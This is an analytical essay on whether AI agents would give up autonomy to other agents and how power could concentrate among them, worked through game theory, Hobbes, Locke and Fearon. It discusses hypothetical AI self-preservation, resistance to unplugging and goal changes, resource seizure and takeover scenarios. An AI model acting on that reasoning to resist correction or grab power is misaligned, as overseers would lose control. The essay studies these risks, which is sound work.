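# Would AI systems give up autonomy to other AI systems, and could power concentrate among them?

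## The claim and the assumptions behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. It might search the web, write and run code, or send messages to people and other programs. Most current agents run on a large language model. Software is easy to copy, so a developer can start one agent or a thousand. Each running copy counts as one agent, even when all of them share a model. People have long asked whether some members of a human group will end up directing the rest, and the same question applies when many agents work side by side.

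One answer is no. Autonomy, meaning an agent's control over its own actions and over the goals those actions serve, is too useful to hand over, and agents have no appetite for running one another. A group of agents would therefore stay flat, with no leader, a leader being an agent whose instructions the others regularly follow. As an argument:

1. Control over one's own actions helps with almost any goal, so no agent cedes it.
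2. AI agents do not seize control from their peers.
3. So no AI leader arises, and power does not concentrate among AI systems.

An agent cedes control when it lets another agent decide what it does, without being forced to, and seizes control when it gains control over another agent's actions or resources against that agent's will.

The argument seems to have no standard written statement. Its parts come from people who were mostly debating whether AI will take power from humans, and some who defend one premise make claims that weaken the other.

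The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, comes closest to the no-ceding premise. He thinks an AI that could build a more capable successor would mostly decline to, because the successor would threaten it in the same way that advanced AI threatens humans. The usual view is that it would build one, since capability helps with any goal. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel. That system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys the maker when the maker tries to intervene. (Salib allows that words like "fear" may be metaphors; he assumes only that the systems act as if they had fears.) His argument no longer applies once an AI can reliably give its successor the right goals. An AI also can't avoid its peers by declining to build them, because they already exist.

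The premise that AI systems would not seize power has better-known defenders. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the same reassuring argument that AI, unlike humans and gorillas, was not shaped by natural selection, and that two equally smart entities can have quite different aims, or none.

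LeCun went further in a post reported in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, where he predicted that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate." Such a drive would secure the no-seizing premise but make the no-ceding one false, since an agent built to submit gives up control readily. LeCun meant submission to humans, but an agent in a group may also receive text from other agents, and only experiments can settle whether its habit of compliance would extend to them.

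### Instrumental convergence

The no-ceding premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced AI system will show unless something explicitly counteracts them.

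His usual example, which he used again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot. Its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, rewards only winning chess games. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent unplugging, even though survival isn't part of its goal. It also has a reason to get money, which buys chess books and computing power. If someone tried to add checkers to its goal, it would resist because it would then play less chess.

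The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged ("goal-content integrity"), better reasoning, better technology, and resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow sums up the position as humility about what a superintelligence would want, but less humility about the means it would use.

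Autonomy is not on Bostrom's list. The closest item is goal-content integrity, which he considers in a sense more fundamental than survival. An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to act on them in the future. This gives it a good reason to stop others from rewriting its goals, but a much weaker reason to stop them from choosing its next action. The agent might expect the other party to choose better, and Bostrom grants that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. If thinking takes a lot of resources, the agent may even prefer to be less able to think. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

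An agent may also have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom describes an agent that keeps missing out on good deals because no partner trusts it to deliver. Such an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect the change. So the premise that *no* agent cedes control is much stronger than the claim in its source, which is about what *many* agents are *likely* to do.

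### Why the same reasoning favours seizing control

If control over one's own actions is useful for almost any goal, control over somebody else's is useful too. A chess robot that can direct a second machine's computing power plays better chess. Omohundro expects an AI system to try to acquire what other agents own, by methods ranging from trade to murder. Salib reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems facing each other. He calls two agents independent if either can achieve its final goal without the other achieving its own, and he argues that independent agents compete for resources and have an incentive to disempower or destroy one another.

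This is a problem for the claim because the best argument that AI systems would never cede autonomy is also an argument that they would seize power. The evolutionary argument that they would never seize power is that AI lacks the motives evolution gave to primates, but an agent without those motives might not try to keep its independence either.

The two premises can still both be true if taking control has greater downsides than keeping it. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith complains that people too often stop at the observation that power is useful. An agent deciding whether to grab power has to weigh how much it values what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, how bad failure would be, and how well it would do without grabbing power. He compares this to an employee who could steal $10 million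 with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She may like her job, and stealing the money would mean lying and then living on the run.

Carlsmith was writing about AI going rogue against humans, but his list also applies to how AIs treat their peers. Keeping its own controls often takes an agent little effort. Attacking an equally capable agent can fail, and failure may provoke retaliation. An agent could consistently guard its own autonomy without trying to take other agents' autonomy.

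But this turns a claim about what AI agents are like into a claim about the balance of power between them. They hold back because the others can hurt them, and only for as long as that is true. Carlsmith points out that an AI able to take over very easily, by many different routes, would no longer be deterred by fear of failure, and its scruples about any particular method would matter much less. Bostrom thought that powerful rivals complicate the usual reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

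### Concentration without ceding or seizing

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because power could concentrate without anyone ceding or seizing it. One agent may grow faster than the rest, for instance by running more copies of itself, or a designer may put one agent in charge before any of them has acted.

It also helps to treat concentration as a matter of degree. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft about worlds with advanced AI, contrasts a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligence defeats all others, with a multipolar one, in which a large population of them competes and coordinates. Plenty of arrangements lie between the two. A simple measure that covers them is the top agent's share of decisions:

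top share = decisions settled by the most powerful agent ÷ all decisions in the group

Take ten agents that each settle 10 decisions a day.

| What happens | Top agent's decisions | All decisions | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Three agents cede all their decisions to a fourth | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| One agent grows to 110 decisions; the other nine stay the same | 110 | 200 | 55% |
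| A designer gives one agent half of the other nine agents' decisions | 55 | 100 | 55% |

In the growth case, the other nine agents each make the same number of decisions as before. Each keeps all of its autonomy, but its share of all decisions falls from a tenth to a twentieth.

The measure is crude because it gives choosing a file name the same weight as choosing who holds the passwords. It also depends on what counts as a single decision-maker. If six of the ten agents run on one model and reliably decide alike, the top share is 10% counted by agent and 60% counted by model. Still, the measure separates whether agents gave up control from whether control became concentrated, which the original claim treats as one question.

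### What an agent can give up

"Giving up autonomy" covers several arrangements, and the case for refusing is much stronger against some than against others.

Delegation is a mild form of giving up autonomy. An agent hands over a limited set of decisions and can take them back, as when an agent that writes software lets another decide which tests to run. Deference to better judgement binds the agent even less, because it keeps deciding whether to listen. For example, a delivery agent might follow a forecasting agent's advice about which roads will flood, and stop if the forecasts prove inaccurate.

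Submission cannot be undone. Omohundro imagines a system so poor that it accepts payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. Afterwards it has no motive to change them back, because it no longer has the goals that would have made it object. He also expects a defeated military system to accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. That case is borderline between submission and seizure, because the defeated system agrees under threat.

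In a merger, two or more agents replace themselves with one agent that serves a compromise between their goals. For example, a paper-clip maker and a steel collector might jointly build a successor that turns half of all the metal into clips and stockpiles the rest. The original agents no longer exist, but each may achieve more of its goal than it would have by fighting.

All of this assumes that each agent has its own goal. Giving up autonomy means something different for copies that share one. Bostrom observes that software able to duplicate itself need not put much value on preserving any particular copy, and that the continuity of its goals may matter more. If two copies of a model are fixing the same fault in a program and one follows the other's plan, the follower loses control over its actions, but its goal is still being pursued. Omohundro argues that losing one copy among many is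 less catastrophic, but that each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

Salib shows how an AI could create a rival by making a copy of itself. Suppose an AI's objective gives it credit only for the paper clips that it produces, and it installs the same rule in a more capable copy. The copy then gets credit only for its own clips, so it does best by removing the original as a competitor for metal, even though the two objectives are worded identically. To avoid this, Salib says, both systems would have to optimise the same function, with one stored value that rises or falls for both together.

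Something similar happens with ordinary language-model agents, which often get their goals from written instructions. Two copies of one model have the same parameters but conflicting goals if one is instructed to buy a house for as little as possible and the other to sell it for as much as possible. So a shared model is, by itself, weak evidence that one agent loses nothing by following another.

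### Two games in which a leader could help

Researchers who study cooperation often use two simple games, and both give a self-interested agent some reason to accept an authority.

In a public goods game, each player gains by contributing nothing, yet all do better if all contribute than if none do. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each and may put any number into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. A token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to the player who put it there, so each player ends up with more by keeping it. If everyone keeps all their tokens, each ends with 10, whereas if everyone contributes them all, each ends with 40 × 1.6 ÷ 4 = 16. A lone free rider among three full contributors ends with 22 (10 kept plus 12 from the pot), while the contributors get 12 each.

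In a common-pool resource game, players share a stock that collapses if they take too much. For example, a lake might hold 100 tonnes of fish, with whatever remains at the end of a season doubling, up to the lake's limit of 100. If five boats take 10 tonnes each, 50 remain and the stock recovers fully. If one boat takes 15 instead, it keeps the extra 5 tonnes, but the stock recovers only to 90, which hurts all five. If every boat takes 20, no fish are left to breed and the game ends. The damage from overfishing carries over into later rounds, unlike in the public goods game, where players can start afresh each round.

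An agent that sets contributions or catch limits could solve either problem. In the public goods example, if four players let one of them set everyone's contribution, each can end with 16 tokens instead of 10. Each player would do better still, ending with 22, if only the other three had to contribute. The coordinator has the same incentive and can act on it by ordering the others to contribute everything while contributing nothing itself.

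## Theory: when it is rational to hand control to another agent

In the four-player game, players who obey a coordinator that contributes nothing end with 12 tokens each, compared with 10 without a coordinator. They are better off even though they give up control over their contributions and the coordinator takes most of the gain.

An agent that values autonomy only as a means to its goal should give it up whenever a peer would achieve that goal better. Philosophers and economists have described several situations where this happens. They were writing about people and firms, but their arguments also apply to AI agents to the extent that they depend on payoffs rather than human feelings.

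### Enforcement

Agents that would all gain from cooperating can promise to cooperate, but a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. Suppose five agents in a public goods game have 20 tokens each, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each token contributed returns 1.6 ÷ 5 = 0.32 tokens to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.68 tokens.

| What the agents do | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
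|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |
| All five contribute everything | 32 | – |
| Four contribute everything, one keeps its tokens | 25.6 | 45.6 |

An agent earns 20 × 0.68 = 13.6 more by keeping all its tokens than by contributing them, whatever the others do. All five agents therefore have the same reason to break the promise, and each knows this.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic response in *Leviathan* (1651), and researchers have since simulated his argument with language-model agents. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in chapter 17. His remedy is for everyone to give up the right of governing themselves to one person or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. The condition is essential because an agent that contributed its 20 tokens alone would get back only 6.4.

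In the token game, Hobbes's sovereign corresponds to an enforcer that can fine agents. A fine above 13.6 tokens for keeping everything removes the temptation to do so, even for an agent that expects the other four to cheat. If the agents believe the threat, the enforcer never has to collect a fine. A purely selfish agent would vote to create this enforcer, because giving up its choice over contributions leaves it with 32 tokens instead of 20.

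The enforcer can charge for this. At a charge of 12 tokens per member each round, the members would do only as well as they would without an enforcer. Suppose the enforcer is one of the five, contributes like the rest, and charges each of the others 12 tokens. It ends with 32 + 48 = 80, while they have 20 each. Its share of the group's tokens has risen from a fifth to a half. If it charges slightly less than 12, every member still gains a little by accepting. Voluntarily ceding control can therefore concentrate resources heavily even when nobody has made a mistake.

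Hobbes's argument depends on people being roughly equal in strength. He argued that the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Nobody is safe alone, so everybody has a reason to want protection. An agent that could defend itself against all its peers would have much less to gain from handing over control.

He also rejected two milder arrangements. He thought a small alliance gives little security because, when numbers are small, a slight addition to one side is enough to win, and that encourages attack. In his view, following one commander for a single battle or war is not enough either, because once the common enemy has gone, the members' interests diverge and they start fighting each other.

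Hobbes started from delegation but ended up with something close to submission. In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, he held that subjects may not replace their ruler without the ruler's permission. The ruler also cannot forfeit power by breaking a promise, because the subjects promise one another that they will obey, and the ruler promises nothing. If the ruler had made a promise, there would be no judge above both sides to decide whether he had kept it, and everyone would have to rely on their own strength. Hobbes also thought the powers of government had to stay together, because a ruler who kept the courts but gave away the army could not enforce a judgment.

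In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes wrote that even this duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect his subjects. A subject may also refuse an order to kill himself or go without food, since no agreement can transfer the right to defend one's own life. A person whose ruler has lost power can go back to defending himself, but an AI agent that had let a peer rewrite its goals would have no similar way to regain its autonomy.

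In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) applies Hobbes's idea to AI by proposing an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI agents delegate power to a collective in exchange for protection and order. He models it on the reverse dominance hierarchy, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's term for a group whose members band together to stop the strongest individual from dominating them. Agents in such a group would cede some control to a coalition to avoid losing all of it to one powerful peer.

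Hendrycks thinks this defence is worth building but doesn't predict that agents will form such a collective unaided. He expects competition to favour selfish agents. He wants humans to help set up the collective and remain part of it, because agents able to unite against a rogue agent could also unite against people. He adds that the scheme is useless if one agent is stronger than all the rest combined.

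### Appointing an agent with different goals

A second reason to cede control is to gain an advantage in bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. If a seller knows that the buyer can raise an offer, the seller has a reason to hold out. The buyer can remove that reason by sending a representative who has no authority to go above a certain price.

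The economists John Vickers (1985) and, separately, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) studied the same effect in competition between firms. In a simple example, firms A and B sell an identical product that costs 3 per unit to make. The price is 24 minus the total number of units they make, and they choose their output at the same time.

If both maximise profit, each makes 7 units. The price is 24 − 14 = 10, and each earns 7 × (10 − 3) = 49.

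Now A's owner publicly appoints a manager who maximises sales revenue and ignores costs. B knows that this manager will produce a lot, so it does best by cutting its own output to keep the price from falling too far. The manager makes 9 units, B makes 6, and the price is 9. A earns 9 × (9 − 3) = 54 and B earns 36. A's owner makes more profit by handing control to this manager than by keeping it, even though the manager isn't trying to make a profit.

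B's owner can do the same, of course.

| | B's owner keeps control | B's owner appoints a revenue-maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **A's owner keeps control** | A 49, B 49 | A 36, B 54 |
| **A's owner appoints a revenue-maximiser** | A 54, B 36 | A 40, B 40 |

It is rational for each owner to cede control to the manager, because that owner does better whatever the other does. But when both cede control, they earn less than if neither had.

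It also works only if B believes that A's owner won't interfere. Once B has settled on 6 units, A's owner could raise A's profit to 56.25 by overruling the manager and making 7.5. If B suspects the owner will do this, it has no reason to cut back. So the owner has to give up the power to intervene until both firms have chosen. This loss of control needs to last for only one decision, and the owner can dismiss the manager before the next.

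An AI agent could likewise have a peer bargain for it under instructions to hold firm. Its rival would need proof that the first agent couldn't take back control. That may be hard to prove if the first agent could do so through a message the rival never sees.

### Mediators

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both prefer mutual sharing to no sharing, but each would most like to keep its own space while the other shares. With convenient numbers, the payoffs are:

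| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they will never meet again, neither can deter the other from defecting by threatening to retaliate later.

Tennenholtz and the game theorist Dov Monderer later studied what happens when the players can call on a mediator, a device that will act for any player who authorises it. The device cannot force anyone to use it, and it always follows the rule that it has announced. Suppose the rule is to cooperate for both players if both authorise it, and to defect on behalf of a player who authorises it alone. The payoffs to one player are then:

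| | Other authorises | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You authorise** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **You cooperate directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Authorising the mediator is never worse than acting for oneself, and it is strictly better when the other player authorises it too. The player doesn't need to trust the other player or guess what it will do. This case is harder to reconcile with the no-ceding premise than Hobbes's, because the agent has reason to cede control even though no one would fine it for refusing. If it insisted on making its own choice, it would give up the higher payoff available when both players authorise the mediator.

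The player must trust the mediator, and a mechanical device is easier to trust than a peer, because an agent offering the same service would have its own goal. The agent could announce the rule, collect both authorisations, and then defect for one client in return for part of the payoff of 5.

Counting the decisions an agent settles can be a misleading way to measure its power. The mediator settles every decision in the group, which would give it a top share of 100%, but it only follows a rule and has no choices to make, so any power belongs to whoever wrote the rule.

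### Programs that read each other

In his 2004 paper, Tennenholtz got the same result without a trusted go-between. Each player submits a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. He took the idea from John von Neumann's point that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The program that both players submit is short:

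```
IF the other player's program is identical to this one
    THEN cooperate
    ELSE defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once. The proof holds for any payoffs where a player gets the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector.

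Tennenholtz then extended the result to any number of players. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it if they all act against it. Programs can make any achievable outcome stable if it gives every player at least its threat point. All players submit the same program, which lists what each player should do, checks the text of everyone's program, and punishes any player whose text differs.

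In the five-agent game, each agent's threat point is 20 tokens, the most it can get if the other four contribute nothing. If all five submit a program that contributes everything when all five texts match and nothing otherwise, each gets 32 tokens. This gives them the full benefit of the cooperation that Hobbes's sovereign would enforce, without having to obey or pay a sovereign.

That counts in favour of the flat group. An agent that submits such a program gives up the ability to change its mind, but it doesn't cede control to another agent. Hobbes inferred that agreements need a common power to enforce them, but this inference fails for agents that can read and verify one another's decision rules.

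But the agreement can still be unequal. The five could also submit a program that lets one named agent keep its tokens while the others contribute everything. The contributors would get 25.6 each, still above 20, so none of them would gain by leaving, and the favoured agent would get 45.6. With two favoured agents, the three contributors would get only 19.2 each, so any of them would do better to withdraw. The theorem doesn't determine which stable agreement a group will pick, so an agent could gain an advantage by proposing first.

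The simple program compares texts, so an extra space in one of them makes both players defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour instead. These can cooperate without being identical, and an opponent can't exploit them by defecting while they cooperate.

Another approach is for each program to simulate the other. If both always did this, they would run forever, so at each step a program may skip the simulation with some small probability and cooperate. According to the 2025 paper *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, simulating programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can unless they share a source of randomness.

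Language-model agents are far from the ideal case. Even two copies of a model with identical instructions may act differently, because their outputs involve random sampling and depend on what each has read so far. An agent that inspects a peer's instructions must also verify that the peer is running on them. If it can't, it faces Hobbes's problem again.

### Following a leader without being forced

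Agents may want a leader even when none of them is tempted to cheat. Hobbes noticed that people in a crowd who each act on their own judgement will "hinder one another", and this can happen even when they all want the same thing.

Suppose five agents have to fix five faults in a program. Each has time to fix one, and they can't see what the others are working on. If each picks a fault at random, they will fix 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.4 different faults on average and duplicate the rest of the work. If one agent posts a list of assignments and the others follow it, they will fix all five.

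The agent that posts the list of who fixes which fault has to be noticed by everyone, but it doesn't have to be cleverer than the rest. Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people settle on because it stands out. An agent can become one by posting first or by having its name at the top of a list of agents. The followers give up very little, since none of them cared which fault it fixed. A group could therefore acquire a leader even though no member wanted to rule. A convention agreed in advance, such as agent 3 taking fault 3, would work equally well if it covered the situation that arose.

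Hobbes thought that bees and ants need no government because their private good is the same as their common good. The fault-fixing agents are in the same position, so they don't need fines, though a coordinator would still be useful to them.

An agent can also benefit from following a peer that knows more. Suppose the agent picks the right repair 60% of the time alone, and a better-informed peer picks it 80% of the time. If there is some chance *q* that the peer deliberately steers the agent to a wrong repair, following it succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so following is better as long as *q* is below 25%. The agent can also check the results and stop following, which can limit the harm if it misjudged the peer.

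John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government*, thought human leadership had often begun like this. Early societies chose their wisest and bravest members to command in war, where divided command is hopeless, and gave them little authority in peacetime. In his account, people set no limits on the first rulers because they trusted them personally. Custom then made the office seem sacred, and worse successors inherited its unrestricted powers. A group of AI agents could make a similar error if the job had long since changed and the group still obeyed whichever agent had posted the first list.

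### Locke's objection to an unchecked ruler

Locke accepted much of Hobbes's diagnosis. Without government, people judge their own disputes unfairly, they lack an agreed law and an impartial judge, and the victim of an injustice is often too weak to do anything about it. Locke thought government was the proper remedy, but he pointed out that absolute monarchs are only men. A ruler whom nobody can question is also a judge in his own case, and he has everyone else's strength behind him.

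Locke argued that no rational creature changes its condition in order to be worse off. He compared submitting to a ruler with arbitrary power for safety to guarding against polecats and foxes by agreeing to be eaten by lions. In his view, a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is in a much worse position than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate individuals, because the commander has 100,000 times the force and nothing guarantees that his will is better than anyone else's.

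Hobbes answered a version of this. He claimed that the worst people suffer under any government is hardly noticeable next to the miseries of civil war, and that a ruler has no reason to ruin his subjects because his own strength depends on theirs. The token game partly supports the second claim, since the enforcer gets its 80 tokens only if the others keep contributing. But this protection depends on the ruler needing its subjects, so an AI leader that could replace its followers with copies of itself would have less reason to leave them anything.

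The dispute comes down to three payoffs and a probability. Let *G* be what an agent gets under a good ruler, *N* what it gets with no ruler, *B* what it gets under a bad one, and *p* the chance that the ruler turns out bad. Submitting is better than refusing when

(1 − *p*) × *G* + *p* × *B* > *N*

which, as long as *G* is larger than *B*, is the same as

*p* < (*G* − *N*) ÷ (*G* − *B*)

Suppose each agent has 20 tokens a round without an enforcer. A good enforcer charges 2 tokens and leaves each agent with 30, while a bad one takes everything. Submitting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a bad enforcer is below 10 ÷ 30, or one third. Hobbes believed that life without a ruler was far worse than this example assumes. If disorder left each agent with only 3 tokens, the acceptable risk would rise to 27 ÷ 30, or 90%. If disorder were worse than the worst ruler, submitting would be better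 at any risk. Locke argued that a bad ruler can leave people much worse off than having no ruler, and that nothing prevents this when the ruler's power is absolute.

### What must hold for submission to pay

All of this assumes a choice between permanent submission and no leader at all. Usually an agent could also delegate.

Take the same enforcer over ten rounds, and let the members remove it after the first round if it turns out bad. A good enforcer gives each of them 300 tokens in total. A bad one costs them the first round, after which they go back to 20 a round and finish with 180. Having no enforcer gives 200. Delegation pays if 300 − 120 × *p* is more than 200, which means a risk of up to five sixths, or about 83%. With permanent submission the limit was one third. The gain from a good leader is the same in both cases. (The sum flatters delegation a little, because a cunning enforcer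 would behave well until the members could no longer remove it.)

Hobbes's best reason for a rational agent to submit is that an authority has little power over people who can leave it. If each agent can withdraw when the enforcer tries to fine it, the fine deters nobody and the group goes back to 20 tokens each. Locke agreed that an agreement means nothing if it leaves every member as free as before. His solution was to let the majority bind each individual. Among the five agents, a single member couldn't escape a fine, but three together could dismiss the enforcer and take back the group's power.

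For that to work, the enforcer has to be stronger than any single member, or it can't collect fines, and weaker than the combined members who would have to unite to remove it. Hobbes's sovereign fails the second condition by design, because the subjects have handed over their combined strength. Hendrycks describes the same failure, through a different argument, when he warns about an agent stronger than all the others combined.

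Locke also wanted the ruler to govern by published rules rather than improvised orders, to take no one's property without consent, and not to pass the power to make laws to anyone else. The last limit would matter in a group of AI agents where a coordinator could hand its role to an agent the others had never assessed. Locke's example of a limited power is an army, where a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but can't order him to hand over a penny. Similarly, a coding agent might obey every instruction about which tests to run but refuse every request for its passwords.

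Submission is therefore rational only under demanding conditions. The agent must expect to do very badly without a leader, and it must have no revocable arrangement, readable program or merger of goals that would protect it nearly as well. If it needs the other agents to cooperate, they must submit too. It must also have good grounds to expect the leader to keep treating it tolerably. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because a leader that needs nothing more from its followers may have no reason to keep its promises.

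An agent that is about to lose everything meets most of these conditions. With *N* close to zero, it would be better off under almost any ruler. One example is Omohundro's defeated military system, which accepts new goals in order to preserve some of its old ones. Hobbes considered this kind of surrender a binding agreement, but Locke held that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power has declared war on that person. The case matters for the no-ceding premise because it shows that an agent can value its autonomy highly, reason correctly and still give it up for good, if a stronger agent has first made the consequences of refusing bad enough.

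## Theory: when seizing control pays and when rivals prevent it

An agent strong enough to make refusal that damaging may not need to attack. It can demand most of what it would win in a fight and still leave its rival slightly better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fail to reach such a deal. His reasoning also applies to AI agents when no human or other authority enforces their agreements with each other. It is the best theoretical support for the no-seizing premise, because fighting is wasteful and two rational agents should be able to find a deal they both prefer.

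### Why a bargain usually beats a fight

Suppose two agents want the same 100 units of computing power. If they fight, the fight destroys 20 units and the winner takes the remaining 80. The stronger agent has a 70% chance of winning, so on average it gets 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from fighting, and the weaker one gets 0.3 × 80 = 24. Both do better by agreeing to any split that gives the stronger agent between 56 and 76 units, because the weaker one then keeps more than 24. This range is 20 units wide because the agents avoid destroying 20 units by not fighting.

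In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, and if they fight, each has an even chance of winning and loses $20 in costs. Each side can expect $30 on average from fighting, so both do better with any whole-dollar split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. In general, if the stake is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and fighting costs A *a* and B *b*, both sides gain from any deal that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

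He measures the losses from fighting relative to what each side stands to gain. If an agent has little use for what its rival owns, even a small loss counts as large. AI agents with no drive to dominate, as Zador and LeCun imagine them, would therefore have many possible agreements that they all prefer to fighting.

But the range depends on the agents' relative strength. If the stronger agent's chance of winning rises to 95%, the range becomes 76 to 96, and that agent can collect at least 76 units without fighting. Branislav Slantchev calls this the "latent use of force" in his lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005). So a growing gap in strength can concentrate resources even if AI agents never attack one another.

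The result also assumes that neither side likes to gamble with the stake. Suppose the stronger agent has a task that needs 80 units and gets no credit for finishing part of it. Its rival will never agree to leave it more than 76 units, so the stronger agent prefers to fight for a 70% chance of winning the 80 units that would survive. An agent instructed to finish one large job could easily be in this position.

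The two agents could instead draw lots for the whole 100 units, with a 70% chance for the stronger one. That would give them the same odds as a fight without destroying anything. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. But if the stronger agent lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still fight with a 70% chance of winning, so the lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result.

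### Hidden strength

A deal can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each agent in the example puts its own chance at 70%, each demands at least 56 of the 100 units, so no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. Agents that are not fully rational might also disagree because the problem is too complicated for them.

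Rival agents could tell each other what they know, but each can gain by appearing stronger than it is. Telling the truth may also give away an advantage. For example, an agent that has found a flaw in its rival's security can't prove it without showing the rival what to repair.

Uncertainty can make it rational to risk a fight that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose the stronger agent would get 65 units from a fight, after costs. The weaker agent would get either 25 or 5, depending on how much damage it would suffer, and the stronger agent thinks the two cases equally likely. If the stronger agent demands 75 of the 100 units at stake, the weaker agent accepts in either case. If it demands 95, the weaker agent accepts half the time and fights the other half, so the stronger agent gets (95 + 65) ÷ 2 = 80 on average. It therefore does better by demanding 95. Talking beforehand doesn't help,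 because the weaker agent would claim it could get 25 from a fight whether or not that was true.

An agent that deals with many peers may fight even when it expects to lose, in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Fearon suggests that small states and groups, such as Finland and the Chechens, have fought much larger powers for this reason. AI agents might avoid some of these fights if they could inspect each other's code and resources, but they would have to be sure the inspection had missed nothing.

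### When power is about to shift

Two agents that know everything about each other can still face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both fails because one could break it later and cannot prove that it will not.

Suppose two agents must divide 100 units in each of two rounds. One has a 70% chance of winning a fight in round one, but its rival is growing, so that chance will fall to 20% by round two. In each round the growing agent proposes a split, and the declining agent accepts it or fights. A fight in round one destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the other 80 plus all 100 in round two.

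| | Declining agent's total | Growing agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| They fight in round one | 0.7 × 180 = 126 | 0.3 × 180 = 54 |
| They split 65–35 in both rounds | 130 | 70 |
| The growing agent gives up all of round one, then bargains from strength | 100 + 16 = 116 | 0 + 84 = 84 |

Both agents prefer the 65–35 split to a fight. But in round two the declining agent can expect only 0.2 × 80 = 16 from fighting, so the growing agent has no reason to leave it 65. The declining agent can foresee that even if it receives everything in round one, it will end with 116, which is less than the 126 it gets on average by attacking immediately. So it attacks, and both do worse than under the split.

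As Fearon points out, the declining agent fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He sees something similar in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth making. He thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war but wasn't enough to cause the war by itself.

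With two rounds, only a large shift in power makes an attack unavoidable. Peace remains possible if the declining agent's chance of winning stays above 32.5%. With more rounds, a much smaller shift is enough, because concessions in one round can't make up for a smaller share of every later round. With ten rounds, a single drop from 70% to 66% gives the declining agent more to gain from attacking than from accepting a deal. A gradual decline is safer. If the chance of winning fell by three points after each round, reaching 43% in the last, the growing agent could always offer enough to prevent an attack.

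The growing agent also has reason to solve this problem, since an attack would leave it with only 54. It could give its rival some of what is making it stronger, such as servers. Fearon finds a precedent in the European balance of power, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. The agent could also submit a readable program that fixes the split for round two, provided its rival could verify that the program would still be running then.

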